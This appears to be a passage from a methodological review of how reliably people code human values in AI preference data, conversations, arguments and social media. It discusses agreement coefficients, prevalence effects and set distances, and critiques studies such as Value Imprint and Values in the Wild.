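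The annotators weren't necessarily careless, because their answers contained some information about which values were more relevant. Sorensen and colleagues collected 18 relevance judgments for each item and compared the share of "relevant" answers with scores from models they had trained. The correlations were modest, at 0.25 to 0.31, but far too strong to be accidental. The annotators had few chances to distinguish more relevant values from less relevant ones, because GPT-4 had written each item for the situation in question.

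How to read these figures also depends on what the check was for. If the aim is to find out whether people accept GPT-4's lists, the 94 to 95% of identical answers is the result, assuming they were "relevant". To find out whether people can tell relevant values from irrelevant ones, the team could have mixed in values written for other situations, as it did when training its models. For example, it gives "economic well-being" as an irrelevant value for the lie to a friend. If answers had been split evenly, with the same 90.3% agreement, kappa would have been 0.81. Even that would mostly have shown that annotators could reject obviously irrelevant values.

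### When a response expresses several values

The calculations so far use one label per decision, but a response can express several values. In the diagnosis comparison, a coder might reasonably label response B as expressing both autonomy and care.

The simplest solution is to treat each value as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate an agreement coefficient for each. Artstein and Poesio describe a study of dialogue, rather than preference data, in which coders could mark several functions for the same utterance. Kappa was 0.76 for whether the utterance answered something, 0.42 for whether it expressed agreement, and 0.15 for whether it committed the speaker to a future action. In a later scheme, coders had to choose a single function, and overall kappa was 0.80. Part of that improvement may have come from preventing coders from recording more than one function.

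Separate coefficients show which values are coded unreliably, but each is subject to the prevalence problem. They also don't show how similar two coders' full lists of values for a response were. To measure that, a team can treat each list as a set and use alpha with a measure of distance between sets. The Jaccard distance is 1 minus the number of shared values divided by the number of distinct values that either coder used. The Dice distance is 1 minus twice the number of shared values divided by the combined length of the two lists. Rebecca Passonneau proposed a simpler scale, with a distance of 0 for identical sets, 1/3 if one contains the other, 2/3 if they only partly overlap, and 1 if they share nothing.

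| Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Exact match | Jaccard | Dice | Passonneau's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autonomy | autonomy, care | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| autonomy, care | autonomy, honesty | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| autonomy | care | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Passonneau (2006) combined her scale with Jaccard's in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*. Artstein and Poesio define MASI as the product of the two distances, which gives 0.17 for the first row of the table. Another common version subtracts the product of the two similarities from 1, which gives 0.67. A paper that reports "alpha with MASI" therefore needs to state its formula. It should also explain how it treats responses to which neither coder assigned any value, since Jaccard's formula then divides zero by zero. If the team counts many such responses as matches, the prevalence problem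 returns.

The choice of distance measure can affect alpha more than the coders do. Artstein and Poesio asked people to mark the stretch of a dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. When they compared the marked stretches as sets of words, alpha was 0.45 with Jaccard distance and 0.55 with Dice. When they compared where the stretches began in the whole dialogue, alpha was 0.998, because everyone marked something near the word and the differences were tiny compared with the length of the dialogue. When they measured positions from the word itself, alpha fell as low as 0.122. They conclude that the usual rules of thumb don't work for weighted coefficients, so a set-based alpha of 0.8 doesn't necessarily show the reliability that Krippendorff's threshold is meant to ensure.

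Some researchers avoid sets altogether. One study of social media posts, discussed later, uses a rank correlation.

### Near misses on Schwartz's circle

Distances can also make some confusions between single labels cost less than others, as Krippendorff's circular weighting does for Schwartz's ten values.

The effect can be large. Suppose two coders use all ten values equally often and match on 60% of a large sample of responses. Without weights, alpha is about 0.56 regardless of how they differ on the other 40%. With circular weights, two labels drawn at random differ by 0.5 on average, so if every mismatch is between neighbours, with a weight of 0.095:

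alpha = 1 − (0.4 × 0.095) / 0.5 = 0.92

If the mismatches are scattered evenly around the circle, alpha is still 0.56, and if they are all between opposites, it is 0.20. The coders who score 0.92 plainly understand the scheme better than those who score 0.20, and only the weighted coefficient shows this. But they still give different labels to four responses in ten, which the 0.92 does not show.

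The weighting assumes equal steps, and also that confusing neighbouring values does little harm. But coders may confuse values for reasons unrelated to the motives that order the circle. Artstein and Poesio make a similar point about a dialogue scheme that groups all questions together, although coders might more easily mistake a yes-no question for a statement than for another kind of question. In the diagnosis comparison, coders are most likely to confuse self-direction with benevolence. These values are two steps apart, so the formula would count the confusion as about a third of a disagreement, regardless of how easily coders could make it.

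The harm from confusing similar values depends on how the codes are used. Mistaking tradition for conformity may hardly matter in an audit that only distinguishes broad groups of values. It could matter a lot when selecting training data, because Liu and colleagues found that values with similar descriptions don't necessarily have similar effects in training.

Software makes it easy to try different weights, which is another reason to choose them in advance. The R package *krippendorffsalpha*, for example, lets users supply their own distance function.

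### A good overall figure can hide a failing code

An overall coefficient depends mostly on the common codes. Suppose two coders give each of 1,000 responses one of three codes:

| | Coder 2: information | Coder 2: care | Coder 2: justice | Total for coder 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: information | 580 | 20 | 15 | 615 |
| Coder 1: care | 20 | 325 | 10 | 355 |
| Coder 1: justice | 15 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
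| Total for coder 2 | 615 | 355 | 30 | 1,000 |

The annotators agree on 91% of the responses, and pi is 0.82, which passes Krippendorff's threshold of 0.800. To check a single code, a team can merge all the others into "not this code" and calculate pi again. This gives 0.85 for information, 0.87 for care and 0.14 for justice.

The matching totals for justice are as misleading as those for honesty in the earlier example. The coders agreed on only five of the 55 responses that at least one of them marked for justice. This disagreement is a particular problem for an audit, because the rare values are often the ones it is meant to investigate.

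Real studies show gaps just as wide. Artstein and Poesio describe one in which six people chose dictionary senses for French words. Average weighted kappa was between 0.41 and 0.46 for verbs, adjectives and nouns, but for individual words it ranged from 0.007 for the adjective "correct" to 0.92 for the noun "détention". Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the whole task was moderately difficult, when some words were easy and others were very difficult.

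### What a study should report

Counts are the most useful thing a study can publish. With few codes, it can print a table like the one above. With dozens of values, it can give four numbers for each value and pair of coders: how many responses both coders marked, only the first marked, only the second marked, and neither marked. Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they trust. Sorensen and colleagues helped readers by printing kappa next to pairwise agreement, since either figure alone would have been misleading.

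The paper should also give alpha for each value, with a confidence interval and the number of responses used to calculate it. AC1 can appear beside alpha but shouldn't replace it. If the team used weights or set distances, it should print the formula, say whether the formula was chosen in advance, and include the unweighted result. Artstein and Poesio also ask researchers to state the number of coders, whether they worked independently, and whether they relied only on the written manual.

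Rare values need a larger sample or one deliberately selected to include them. Under the rule of five chance agreements per code, a value found in 3% of responses would require a sample of more than 5,500 responses. A team can save work by adding responses that seem likely to express the value, but it must then report that the coefficient applies to the enriched sample. The coders who were right 95% of the time would score 0.81 on a sample in which half the responses expressed justice, but only 0.14 on a dataset in which 1% did.

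If a value still fails, the team should say so next to any percentage it reports for that value, or leave the percentage out. In the three-code example, it could publish its figures for information and care but would have to say that its coders couldn't identify justice.

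## What reliability have studies of AI preference and conversation data reported?

Only one study appears to have measured chance-corrected agreement between people who independently coded the values in preference data. *Value Imprint*, by Obi and colleagues, reports an alpha of 0.85, above Krippendorff's threshold of 0.800. Most other researchers have either asked people to check value labels that a language model proposed, which is an easier task, or coded different material, such as people's own accounts of what they want from AI.

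### How the *Value Imprint* team coded its sample

Obi and colleagues drew their codebook from philosophy rather than from the preference data. They searched nine journals for the phrase "human value", collected 2,361 articles and kept the 120 they judged relevant to AI. They assigned one dominant value to each article and grouped these values into seven broad categories. Justice, for example, includes human and animal rights, fairness, autonomy and dignity.

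The researchers applied the seven categories to 6,501 items randomly drawn from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Each item is a conversation between a user and an assistant, and each got a single code. They acknowledge that an item often expresses several values, so coders must judge subjectively which one dominates.

Five researchers did the coding. Four had graduate-level training in fields including ethics, computer science and design, and the fifth was an undergraduate studying web programming. After several rounds of discussion and trial coding, all five independently coded the same 200 items, which gave the alpha of 0.85. For the main coding, they divided up the items, met regularly to check each other's codes, and settled discrepancies by discussing them, refining the codebook or bringing in another annotator.

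| Category | Items coded | Share | Expected among 200 items | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | 2,403 | 37.0% | 74 | 0.83 |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 1,999 | 30.7% | 61 | 0.82 |
| Duty/Accountability | 619 | 9.5% | 19 | 0.81 |
| Civility/Tolerance | 495 | 7.6% | 15 | 0.81 |
| Empathy/Helpfulness | 396 | 6.1% | 12 | 0.63 |
| Well-being/Peace | 386 | 5.9% | 12 | 0.65 |
| Justice/Human and Animal Rights | 203 | 3.1% | 6 | 0.88 |

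The fourth column assumes that the 200 test items had the same mix of values as the full sample. The last column is about a classifier that the team later trained on its codes.

### How much does the 0.85 show?

All five coders took part in the test and worked separately, and the team calculated a chance-corrected coefficient before starting the main coding. Many studies skip these steps.

Obi and colleagues give no confidence interval and no alpha for the separate categories, either in the paper or in its appendix. The data files that the appendix lists hold the classifier's labels, not the five coders' separate codes, so readers can't use them to recalculate the figure. The published shares do allow a rough reconstruction. Squaring and adding them gives an expected agreement of 0.254, and so:

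Ao = 0.254 + 0.85 × (1 − 0.254) = 0.888

Two coders therefore agreed, on average, on about 89% of the items. Five coders form ten pairs, so the 200 items gave 2,000 comparisons, and the codes differed in about 224 of them. An item with one dissenter produces four mismatches, and an item with five different codes produces ten, so the coders were unanimous on roughly 144 to 178 of the 200 items.

The two-coder formula used earlier gives a standard error of 0.03 and a 95% interval of about 0.79 to 0.91. The actual interval should be narrower because there were five coders, so overall alpha was clearly above 0.667 and probably above 0.800.

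The result is much weaker evidence about the rare categories. Only about six of the 200 items would have been Justice. Suppose the coders used that code for 3.1% of their labels but never agreed on a case. Each Justice label would then conflict with every other coder's label for the same item, and these conflicts would make up 6.2% of all comparisons. Given the expected disagreement of 0.746, they would lower alpha by only 0.08 (0.062 / 0.746). The team could therefore have scored 0.85 without ever agreeing on Justice, as long as other disagreements lowered alpha by no more than 0.07.

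The rule of thumb that each code needs five chance agreements leads to a similar conclusion. With two coders, 200 items are enough to judge reliability for Information Seeking and Wisdom/Knowledge but not for the other five categories, and Justice would need about 5,100 items.

It is also unclear how well other people could reproduce the codes. The five coders were apparently the paper's five authors, and they had discussed the categories at length before the test, which tends to inflate agreement. Obi and colleagues conclude that several coders can apply the same labels consistently "once they understand the human values taxonomy". A new team with only the published codebook would lack the part of that understanding that came from the coders' discussions.

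Discussions like these are common. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025), three coders and a lead researcher checked a chatbot's answers against nine values, and they too began with a joint session to refine the categories. Such sessions probably make the final dataset more consistent. In *Value Imprint*, the 0.85 applies only to the codebook the team was still refining before the main coding.

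### Information or knowledge?

The two largest categories are hard to tell apart by their definitions. The codebook defines Information Seeking as the pursuit of information for immediate, practical use, and Wisdom/Knowledge as the pursuit of deeper understanding. Obi and colleagues add that Information Seeking is more specific and urgent.

Their example of Information Seeking is a user who asks for the closest place to get a flu vaccination. The assistant names a county clinic in Binghamton, New York. The request fits the definition well because the user wants one particular fact and plans to act on it.

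Their example of Wisdom/Knowledge is a user who asks which branch of the military has the most personnel. The assistant replies that the United States military has more than a million active members and lists its branches, without saying which is the largest. The question is as specific as the one about the flu and has an equally short answer. It seems less urgent, but that depends on why the user asked, since someone filling in a quiz sheet needs the answer immediately. The question also hardly resembles the codebook's own illustration of Wisdom/Knowledge, which is wanting to understand how rain forms.

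The coders separated the two categories to some extent. If they had guessed at random between them and agreed perfectly on everything else, overall alpha would have been about 0.55. But if all their disagreements had been between these two categories, alpha for the pair alone would have been 0.67, only just enough for tentative conclusions. The true alpha for the pair is probably higher.

The two categories together make up 68% of the sample, so the audit's main finding, that the data are mostly about supplying information, holds wherever the line between them falls. This uncertainty does affect which of the two is more common. The coders found more Information Seeking, while the classifier, applied to the whole dataset, found slightly more Wisdom/Knowledge (about 34% against 32%).

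Other category boundaries look just as difficult. The codebook lists privacy under Duty, but the team's description of the Justice items also includes respect for privacy. A user who asks for the fastest way to lose ten pounds seems to want practical information, but the team coded this conversation as Well-being.

In the diagnosis comparison, response B suggests asking the father what he wants to know, and four categories could apply to it. Autonomy falls under Justice, kindness under Empathy, and integrity under Duty. The fourth category covers seeking information for immediate use, which also fits because the user wants advice before the next hospital visit. Coders who had discussed similar cases might know which category to prefer, but a newcomer with only the written definitions would have to guess.

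### What the classifier adds

Obi and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify texts, on 80% of the coded items and kept the rest for testing. They report an F1 score for each category. For Justice, for example, this score combines the share of the classifier's Justice labels that match the team's with the share of the team's Justice labels that the classifier finds. In their conference slides, they report that the classifier matched 80% of the team's codes overall.

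The F1 scores are indirect evidence of how reliable the coding was, because a classifier can't learn to predict labels that coders assign haphazardly. Given the score of 0.88 for Justice, the coders probably agreed on that category at least some of the time. However, the test set contained only about 40 Justice items, and a classifier can do well by relying on a few words, such as "slave" or "illegal".

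The classifier scored lowest on Empathy and Well-being, at 0.63 and 0.65. Overlap between the two categories is a more likely cause than the shortage of examples that the team blames, because Justice had about half as many examples and scored highest. One of the paper's examples of Empathy is a user with anxiety who wants to feel more comfortable around people, although the codebook lists mental health under Well-being. If the classifier confuses these categories because their definitions overlap, human coders may well confuse them too, and only a separate alpha for each category would show it.

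The test scores may also overstate the classifier's performance. It labelled only 1.8% of responses in the full dataset as Justice, compared with 3.1% in the coded sample. If the true share in the full dataset is 3.1%, the classifier's F1 for Justice there could be at most 0.72, even if every Justice label it assigned were correct. So either the coded sample contained unusually many Justice items, or the classifier did worse on the rest of the data than on the test set.

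Finally, the team checked 500 of the classifier's labels and judged 84% of them correct, slightly more than the 80% that matched on the test set, where people had assigned codes without the classifier's help. The checked items may have been easier, but people may also accept a label they would not have chosen.

### Approving a label is easier than choosing one

In *Values in the Wild*, a study of values in ordinary conversations with Claude, Huang and colleagues relied on reviewers' approval of a model's output. Six reviewers checked the output for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They were told to think of the values they would have named, then check that the model's list covered these well and that its reasoning did not read too much or too little into the conversation. They approved the values attributed to the AI in 79 of the 80 conversations (98.8%).

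In the study's main text, the team describes this as human reviewers verifying that the values accurately represent the conversations, but in the appendix it acknowledges as a limitation that it did no interrater reliability testing. The 98.8% therefore can't be compared with an alpha, or even with percent agreement between coders.

Suppose a response supports three codes equally well, as response B arguably supports honesty, autonomy and care. Two coders who each pick one of the three at random will agree a third of the time. A reviewer shown any one of these codes will find it reasonable, so the approval rate will be 100% even though the coders usually disagree.

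Reviewers may also be swayed by the model's reasoning, which gives them an argument for each label. Asking them to think of their own values first should help, but they still have to decide whether a differently worded list is close enough. Some labels are also hard to reject: the model assigned "helpfulness" to 23.4% of conversations and "professionalism" to 22.9%, and a reviewer could probably accept either for almost any polite answer. The team could have tested this by including some lists from other conversations. If reviewers had approved many of those too, the 98.8% would mean very little.

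The approval rates themselves suggest that strictness matters, since reviewers accepted a smaller share of the model's answers when only one could be right. To classify how the AI had responded to the user's values, the model had to choose one of seven options, such as "mild support" or "strong support", and reviewers approved 90.0% of its choices. Huang and colleagues report that reviewers found it difficult to tell degrees of support apart, partly because an assistant is expected to be helpful and enthusiastic anyway.

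Chetvergov and colleagues compared human and model labels more directly. Two language models jointly selected one of Schwartz's ten values for each of 1,000 short Russian texts, which were not preference data. Two annotators from a group of twelve then each chose the most prominent value in each text. At least one annotator chose the models' value for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 62.4% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.58.

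Annotators supported 95% of the models' labels, but two annotators reading the same text chose the same value less than two thirds of the time. In about a third of the texts, one annotator matched the models and the other did not. Both annotators agreed on a different value from the models' in only about 13 texts. The models' labels were therefore nearly always defensible, but another reader would often have chosen a different one.

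### Newer work on preference data

Obi and colleagues had coders independently apply a full codebook to preference data and reported chance-corrected agreement. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done the same. The closest is Arora, Schluter and colleagues' *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026). They used a language model to list the values expressed in the responses of four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. For each of 15 values, they then selected pairs in which only one response expressed it, and trained models on those pairs.

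To check the selection, they took 100 responses for each value and had three annotators read each response. The annotators saw four values, the model's and three distractors, and could tick any number, including none. This test is stricter than approving a label, because the annotators didn't know which value the model had found. It is still easier than ordinary coding, because they chose from only four values and the model had already picked out responses that seemed to express one of them.

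On average, at least one of the three annotators ticked the model's value for 77% of the responses. That figure is hard to interpret alone. If each annotator had ticked one box at random, at least one would have ticked the model's value 58% of the time. If each had ticked two at random, the rate would have been 88%.

Arora and colleagues also looked at the values that all three annotators ticked. They dropped the 46% of responses for which the annotators had no answer in common. In 77% of the rest, the shared answers included the model's value. All three annotators therefore ticked the model's value for roughly 42% of all the responses, compared with 12.5% if each had ticked two answers at random. The annotators clearly recognised something in common, but for most responses at least one of them did not tick the model's value.

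The results differed greatly by value:

| Value | At least one annotator ticked it | Average overlap between annotators (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 99% | 0.67 |
| Legality | 94% | 0.55 |
| Honesty | 84% | 0.46 |
| Justice | 79% | 0.47 |
| Discretion | 63% | 0.37 |
| Curiosity | 54% | 0.52 |
| Empathy | 38% | 0.53 |

The last column compares the sets of values that annotators ticked, with 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Arora and colleagues don't give a chance-corrected coefficient, but two annotators who each ticked two of the four boxes at random would average 0.39. The overlap for discretion is no higher than that. This comparison is rough, because the result depends on how many boxes annotators ticked and how responses for which nobody ticked anything are treated.

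Annotators' answers overlapped more for empathy than for most other values, but the annotators seldom found empathy where the model had. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect every assistant to sound empathetic and mark the value only when a response goes beyond that. The model apparently counted ordinary politeness as well. A codebook could settle this with one sentence stating how much empathy a response must show before the value is marked.

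The instructions themselves caused some of the confusion. Under them, a follow-up question could express engagement, curiosity, an attempt at personalization or a combination of these, and annotators often mixed up curiosity and engagement. Their example of honesty was text that mentions the assistant's limitations or capabilities. By that description, neither response in the diagnosis comparison would express honesty, even though the user is asking whether to tell the truth.

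### When a second person codes independently

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports lower agreement than *Value Imprint*, but its second coder had less help. The team coded values in people's descriptions of what they want from AI, rather than in preference comparisons. One annotator coded the whole dataset, and a second independently coded a 10% sample. Their kappa, averaged across categories with more weight for common ones, was 0.49, which is too low for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule.

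A language model's codes agreed slightly better with the first annotator's than the second annotator's did, with a kappa of 0.55 compared with 0.49 on the same sample. But the first annotator had seen the model's results before coding the full dataset, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the model coded better than the second annotator. The paper notes this risk of contamination and treats the 0.49 as the cleaner check.

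The human and the model shared nine of their ten most common values, although the model assigned codes more freely. As in the earlier worked examples, they had similar totals but often disagreed about individual texts.

Independent coders can agree much more closely on the values in some model output. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators judged 240 texts that GPT-4o had written for the study's tasks. They coded whether each value was present and what stance the text took towards it, with a kappa of 0.81 for both judgments. Texts written for a study of values may express them more plainly than a typical chatbot answer, so this result may not carry over to preference data.

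The difference between 0.49 and 0.85 is hard to explain from the published details. *Value Imprint* used only seven categories and coders who had trained together, while the other study coded a longer list of values in a different kind of text. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, reports agreement in more useful detail, though its annotators coded relational risks, such as emotional overreliance, rather than values. It gives the alpha for each code, calculated before the annotators resolved their disagreements, and the number of units used to calculate it. The median alpha was 0.76. Of the 49 codes, 12 scored above 0.80, 22 scored between 0.60 and 0.80, and two scored below 0.60. The team could not estimate alpha for the other 13.

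The same study reports a median raw agreement of 76.5%, which can't be ordinary agreement between pairs of annotators. If pairs agree on a yes-or-no code 76.5% of the time, its alpha can be at most about 0.53, even when the answers are evenly split. The team probably used a stricter count, such as requiring all of a unit's annotators to match. Publishing the individual codes would let readers check this, and for *Value Imprint* would also show whether the coders agreed about Justice.

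## How well do people agree when they code values in other texts?

Researchers have measured agreement on values more often in arguments, social media posts and news than in preference data. They usually find much lower agreement than the 0.85 in *Value Imprint*. Even specialists in the psychology of values reached an overall alpha of only 0.546 when they coded news and party manifestos after a shared training program. But the tasks vary widely. Some coders check a text for every value on a list, some rate how strongly it expresses each value, and others must pick one value.

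### Checking for every value on a list

In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) collected 5,270 short arguments on public questions and a list of 54 narrow values, most of them from Schwartz's surveys. Three crowdworkers read each argument. For each value, they judged whether the person making the argument might justify it by saying that it is good to be or have what the value describes. The final labels for the argument that austerity would reduce a country's deficit were "have no debts", "have a stable society" and "be responsible".

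Kiesel and colleagues picked 27 crowdworkers to do most of the work after checking their answers to a few trial tasks. Alpha averaged 0.49 across the values. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to annotators confusing some of the values because it was hard to handle 54 at once. The annotators also worked quickly, averaging 2 minutes and 40 seconds per argument, or about three seconds per question.

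Percent agreement would be much higher than alpha. In the American arguments, which make up 95% of the dataset, the average value applied to about 8% of arguments. For a value that common, an alpha of 0.49 means two annotators gave the same answer about 92% of the time, mostly because both said no. When one annotator said yes, another also said yes only about 53% of the time.

A later study suggests that a codebook's reliability can change with new material and a different mix of coders. In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024) applied the same 54 questions to 4,780 new arguments, including some from Islamic religious texts and *New York Times* editorials. They rehired 13 of the original 27 crowdworkers. Alpha was 0.41, although it may have been averaged differently in the two papers.

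Moral categories have been at least as hard to code. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into five pairs of virtues and vices: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. For *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020), Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues had 13 trained undergraduates check 35,108 tweets for these ten categories, with at least three students reading each tweet. The team told the students to aim for consistency but, to avoid inflating agreement artificially, not to adopt shortcuts that would override their own judgment.

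Hoover and colleagues describe the resulting Fleiss' kappas as relatively low, but consider agreement reasonably high after adjusting for prevalence. Their adjustment is somewhat suspect because, for a yes-or-no code, it is equivalent to the coefficient S, which treats both answers as equally likely by chance. Students who each marked a random 5% of tweets for purity would agree on 90.5% of them and get an adjusted kappa of 0.81.

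Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) reanalyzed the same tweets in *Learning Moral Diversity* and found low to moderate alphas. Agreement was noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness, and they take this as a sign that the first three are more subjective. But those three are also the rarest, with annotators marking purity 9.3% of the time and care about 20%. Rarity alone could produce a gap of this kind, even if purity were no harder to recognize. The imaginary coders from earlier, who were right 95% of the time, would get an alpha of about 0.70 for a code they used as often as care and 0.44 for one they used as often as purity.

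In *The Pulse of Mood Online* (2024), five annotators practiced on 50 tweets over two training sessions, discussed their answers, and then separately labeled 850 tweets drawn at random from a collection posted in the Los Angeles area. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.30 for the moral categories and 0.42 for emotions. The annotators therefore agreed less about morality than about emotions, though differences in how common the categories were may have contributed.

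### Rating how strongly a post expresses a value

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) asked people to rate each of Schwartz's 19 values from 0 to 6, so they didn't have to decide how much of a value is enough for a "yes". The 1,079 participants each rated 30 posts from X, covering 5,211 posts in all, with a median of six people per post. Participants first worked through four training posts until they got the answers right, then took a short test on four more. The team excluded anyone who got fewer than two of the test posts right.

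In one example, a post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone agreed that it strongly expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read it as a reminder to be humble about what we can tell from looking at others.

To measure agreement, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by each person's ratings of a post and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The average correlation was 0.201 between two people, and 0.260 between one person and the average of everyone else who rated the post.

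The team calls this measure extremely conservative and warns against judging quality by its absolute size. Most ratings are zero, so raising one value by a single point can move it past many others in the ranking. If one person gives a post one point for caring, another gives it one point for tolerance, and both rate everything else zero, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their correlation is slightly negative (−1/18). If both rate every value zero, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the team leaves the pair out.

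The method of collecting ratings could also lower agreement. Participants first marked which broad groups of values were present, then saw only the narrower values in those groups. If two people disagreed about a broad group, one of them never rated the values inside it.

In other ways, the measure can overstate agreement. It ignores how high the ratings are, so someone who rates caring 6 and tolerance 3 ranks them in the same order as someone who rates them 2 and 1. Some values also get higher ratings on nearly all posts. On posts not chosen to represent the value in question, humility averaged 1.35 and personal security 0.21. Two people who always rated humility above personal security, without reading the posts, would tend to have a positive correlation. The 0.201 is therefore not a chance-corrected coefficient, and it may not be a lower bound on one.

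Epstein and colleagues also report how far each person's ratings were from the other raters', which is easier to interpret. The average gap was 1.11 points on the seven-point scale. It was largest for caring and humility, at 1.62, and smallest for personal security, at 0.41. But people hardly ever saw personal security in a post, so most of them agreed on zero.

How much people held a value themselves predicted how they rated posts for it for eight of the 19 values: dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security. Coders are supposed to describe the text regardless of their own priorities, but evidently many don't fully do so. The three values with the largest gaps between raters, caring, humility and dependability, aren't among the eight, so people's own values don't obviously explain the worst disagreements.

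The same study compared people with three versions of a model, using posts kept out of training:

| Compared with an individual's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other people | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on the consensus for 600 high-agreement posts | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

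People agreed with the trained model more than with each other. A model that predicts the average reading avoids much of the random variation in any one person's ratings, so the higher agreement doesn't mean that its interpretations of the posts were better than theirs. Most of the improvement from 0.201 to 0.334 came from predicting the consensus. Only the last 0.04 came from adjusting for how each person tended to read posts, based on their answers to 25 calibration questions.

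### Choosing one value

Chetvergov and colleagues gave their annotators the simpler task of choosing one value per text. Throughout the task, the annotators could consult a guide with definitions and examples of Schwartz's ten values. They agreed on 62.4% of 1,000 short Russian texts (a kappa of 0.582).

The texts were probably much clearer than average. One language model assigned values to 70,649 texts. A second model labeled 43,165 of these, with "no value" as an option, and the two models' labels matched on only about a third of those. From that third, the team took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, limiting how many came from any one source. Annotators never saw the texts that the models had labeled differently, and would probably have agreed less on them.

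Requiring annotators to pick one value also hides some of their agreement. If two people both see autonomy and care in a text but differ about which is more prominent, they count as disagreeing completely. Kiesel and colleagues let their crowdworkers say yes to more than one value.

Chetvergov and colleagues then tested 20 language models on the same texts, giving them only the names of the values. The models matched the reference labels 68.3% of the time. Of their errors, 50.9% were between neighboring values on Schwartz's circle, compared with the 24.4% expected from how often each model used each wrong label. For most errors between neighbors, the reference value was the model's second or third choice.

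These near misses can still distort an audit if they mostly go in one direction. The models labeled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism, typically because they treated concern for everyone as kindness between individuals. As a result, universalism made up 10% of the texts but only 5.8% of the models' labels. Human coders working from definitions might make different mistakes, but a weighted coefficient would make one-sided confusion like this look minor in their labels too.

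### Do experts agree more?

The best evidence on expert coders comes from *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026), a project that produced the Touché24-ValueEval dataset. Its 66 annotators had research experience in human or cultural values. They read 2,648 news articles and manifesto excerpts in nine languages, marked passages that expressed a value, and assigned each one or more of Schwartz's 19 values.

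Before starting, the annotators practiced on flashcards of increasing difficulty and all coded the same political speech. During the year of coding, the leaders of the language groups met weekly with the project team to settle difficult cases and update the guide. Overall alpha was 0.486 for the 19 values and 0.546 when the team combined them into the original ten.

Agreement on the ten values varied widely between languages, from 0.367 for German to 0.696 for Greek. Only the Greek and French groups scored above 0.667. The Greek group had only five annotators, but small groups don't always agree more, since the four Dutch annotators reached only 0.411.

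The team's alpha may make agreement look higher than it was, because the team calculated it only from passages where two annotators' markings overlapped by at least half. In one example, both annotators marked a sentence about finding qualified drivers so that children could get to school safely. One assigned universalism and the other security, so this counted as a disagreement. If one of them had seen no value in the sentence, the calculation would have excluded it. The language leaders had also chosen articles that seemed likely to express values.

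Scharfbillig and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts' alphas were only about 0.10 higher than those of non-experts. They argue that experts are still worth the expense because their judgments follow the theory more closely. In their own project, senior researchers reviewed the disagreements and chose the final labels, so the published dataset should be more consistent than the alphas suggest. Scharfbillig and colleagues don't show whether another group of reviewers would have made the same choices.

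### Does a shorter list help?

Combining Scharfbillig and colleagues' 19 values into ten raised alpha by 0.06 with the same annotations. Merging values raises agreement only if coders were confusing the ones being merged, so some of the disagreements were between closely related values, such as the two kinds of security. For the Italian group, though, alpha rose only from 0.609 to 0.610.

Annotators can agree poorly even when they have only three categories. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) examines the coding of evaluative language in TED talks, which differs from value coding but involves similar judgments. Twenty-four linguistics students, trained in a semester-long course, decided whether each sentence was evaluative. They labeled each evaluative sentence as expressing a feeling, judging a person's behavior or character, or assessing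 a thing, and could choose more than one label.

Two students coded each talk, and alpha for the three labels ranged from −0.04 to 0.54 across subject areas. One student labeled the sentence "I think it's been a weird 100 years" an assessment of a thing, and the other labeled it a judgment of behavior. The instructions were to code the sentence's overall meaning, but they didn't specify whether to focus on what it stated or what it implied. Imamovic and colleagues think this ambiguity contributed to the low agreement, along with tiredness, limited English and the lack of discussion between the two students.

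The students often disagreed even about whether a sentence was evaluative. Cohen's kappa for that question was above 0.50 in only four of the eleven subject areas. Scharfbillig and colleagues' alpha leaves out this kind of disagreement when only one annotator marks a passage.

The University of Helsinki's *Agree to Disagree* reports even lower agreement among annotators who worked alone and could assign up to three values to each text. Agreement on the Finnish and Slovenian texts was poor by every measure except a weighted kappa for Finnish, which was slightly above 0.2.

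### The results side by side

| Study | Task | Codes | Coders and training | Selection of items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obi and colleagues (preference data) | One code per conversation | 7 | Five researchers who had discussed and practiced the scheme | Random sample | Alpha 0.85 |
| Kiesel and colleagues | Yes or no for each value in an argument | 54 | 27 crowdworkers chosen after trial tasks | Mostly arguments above a quality threshold | Mean alpha 0.49 |
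| Mirzakhmedova and colleagues | Same | 54 | 13 of the same crowdworkers | More varied sources | Alpha 0.41 |
| Hoover and colleagues | Yes or no for each moral category in a tweet | 10 | 13 students with repeated training | Mostly tweets that software rated as moral | "Relatively low" Fleiss' kappas |
| *The Pulse of Mood Online* | Moral categories in a tweet | Several | Five annotators, two training sessions | Random tweets | Fleiss' kappa about 0.30 |
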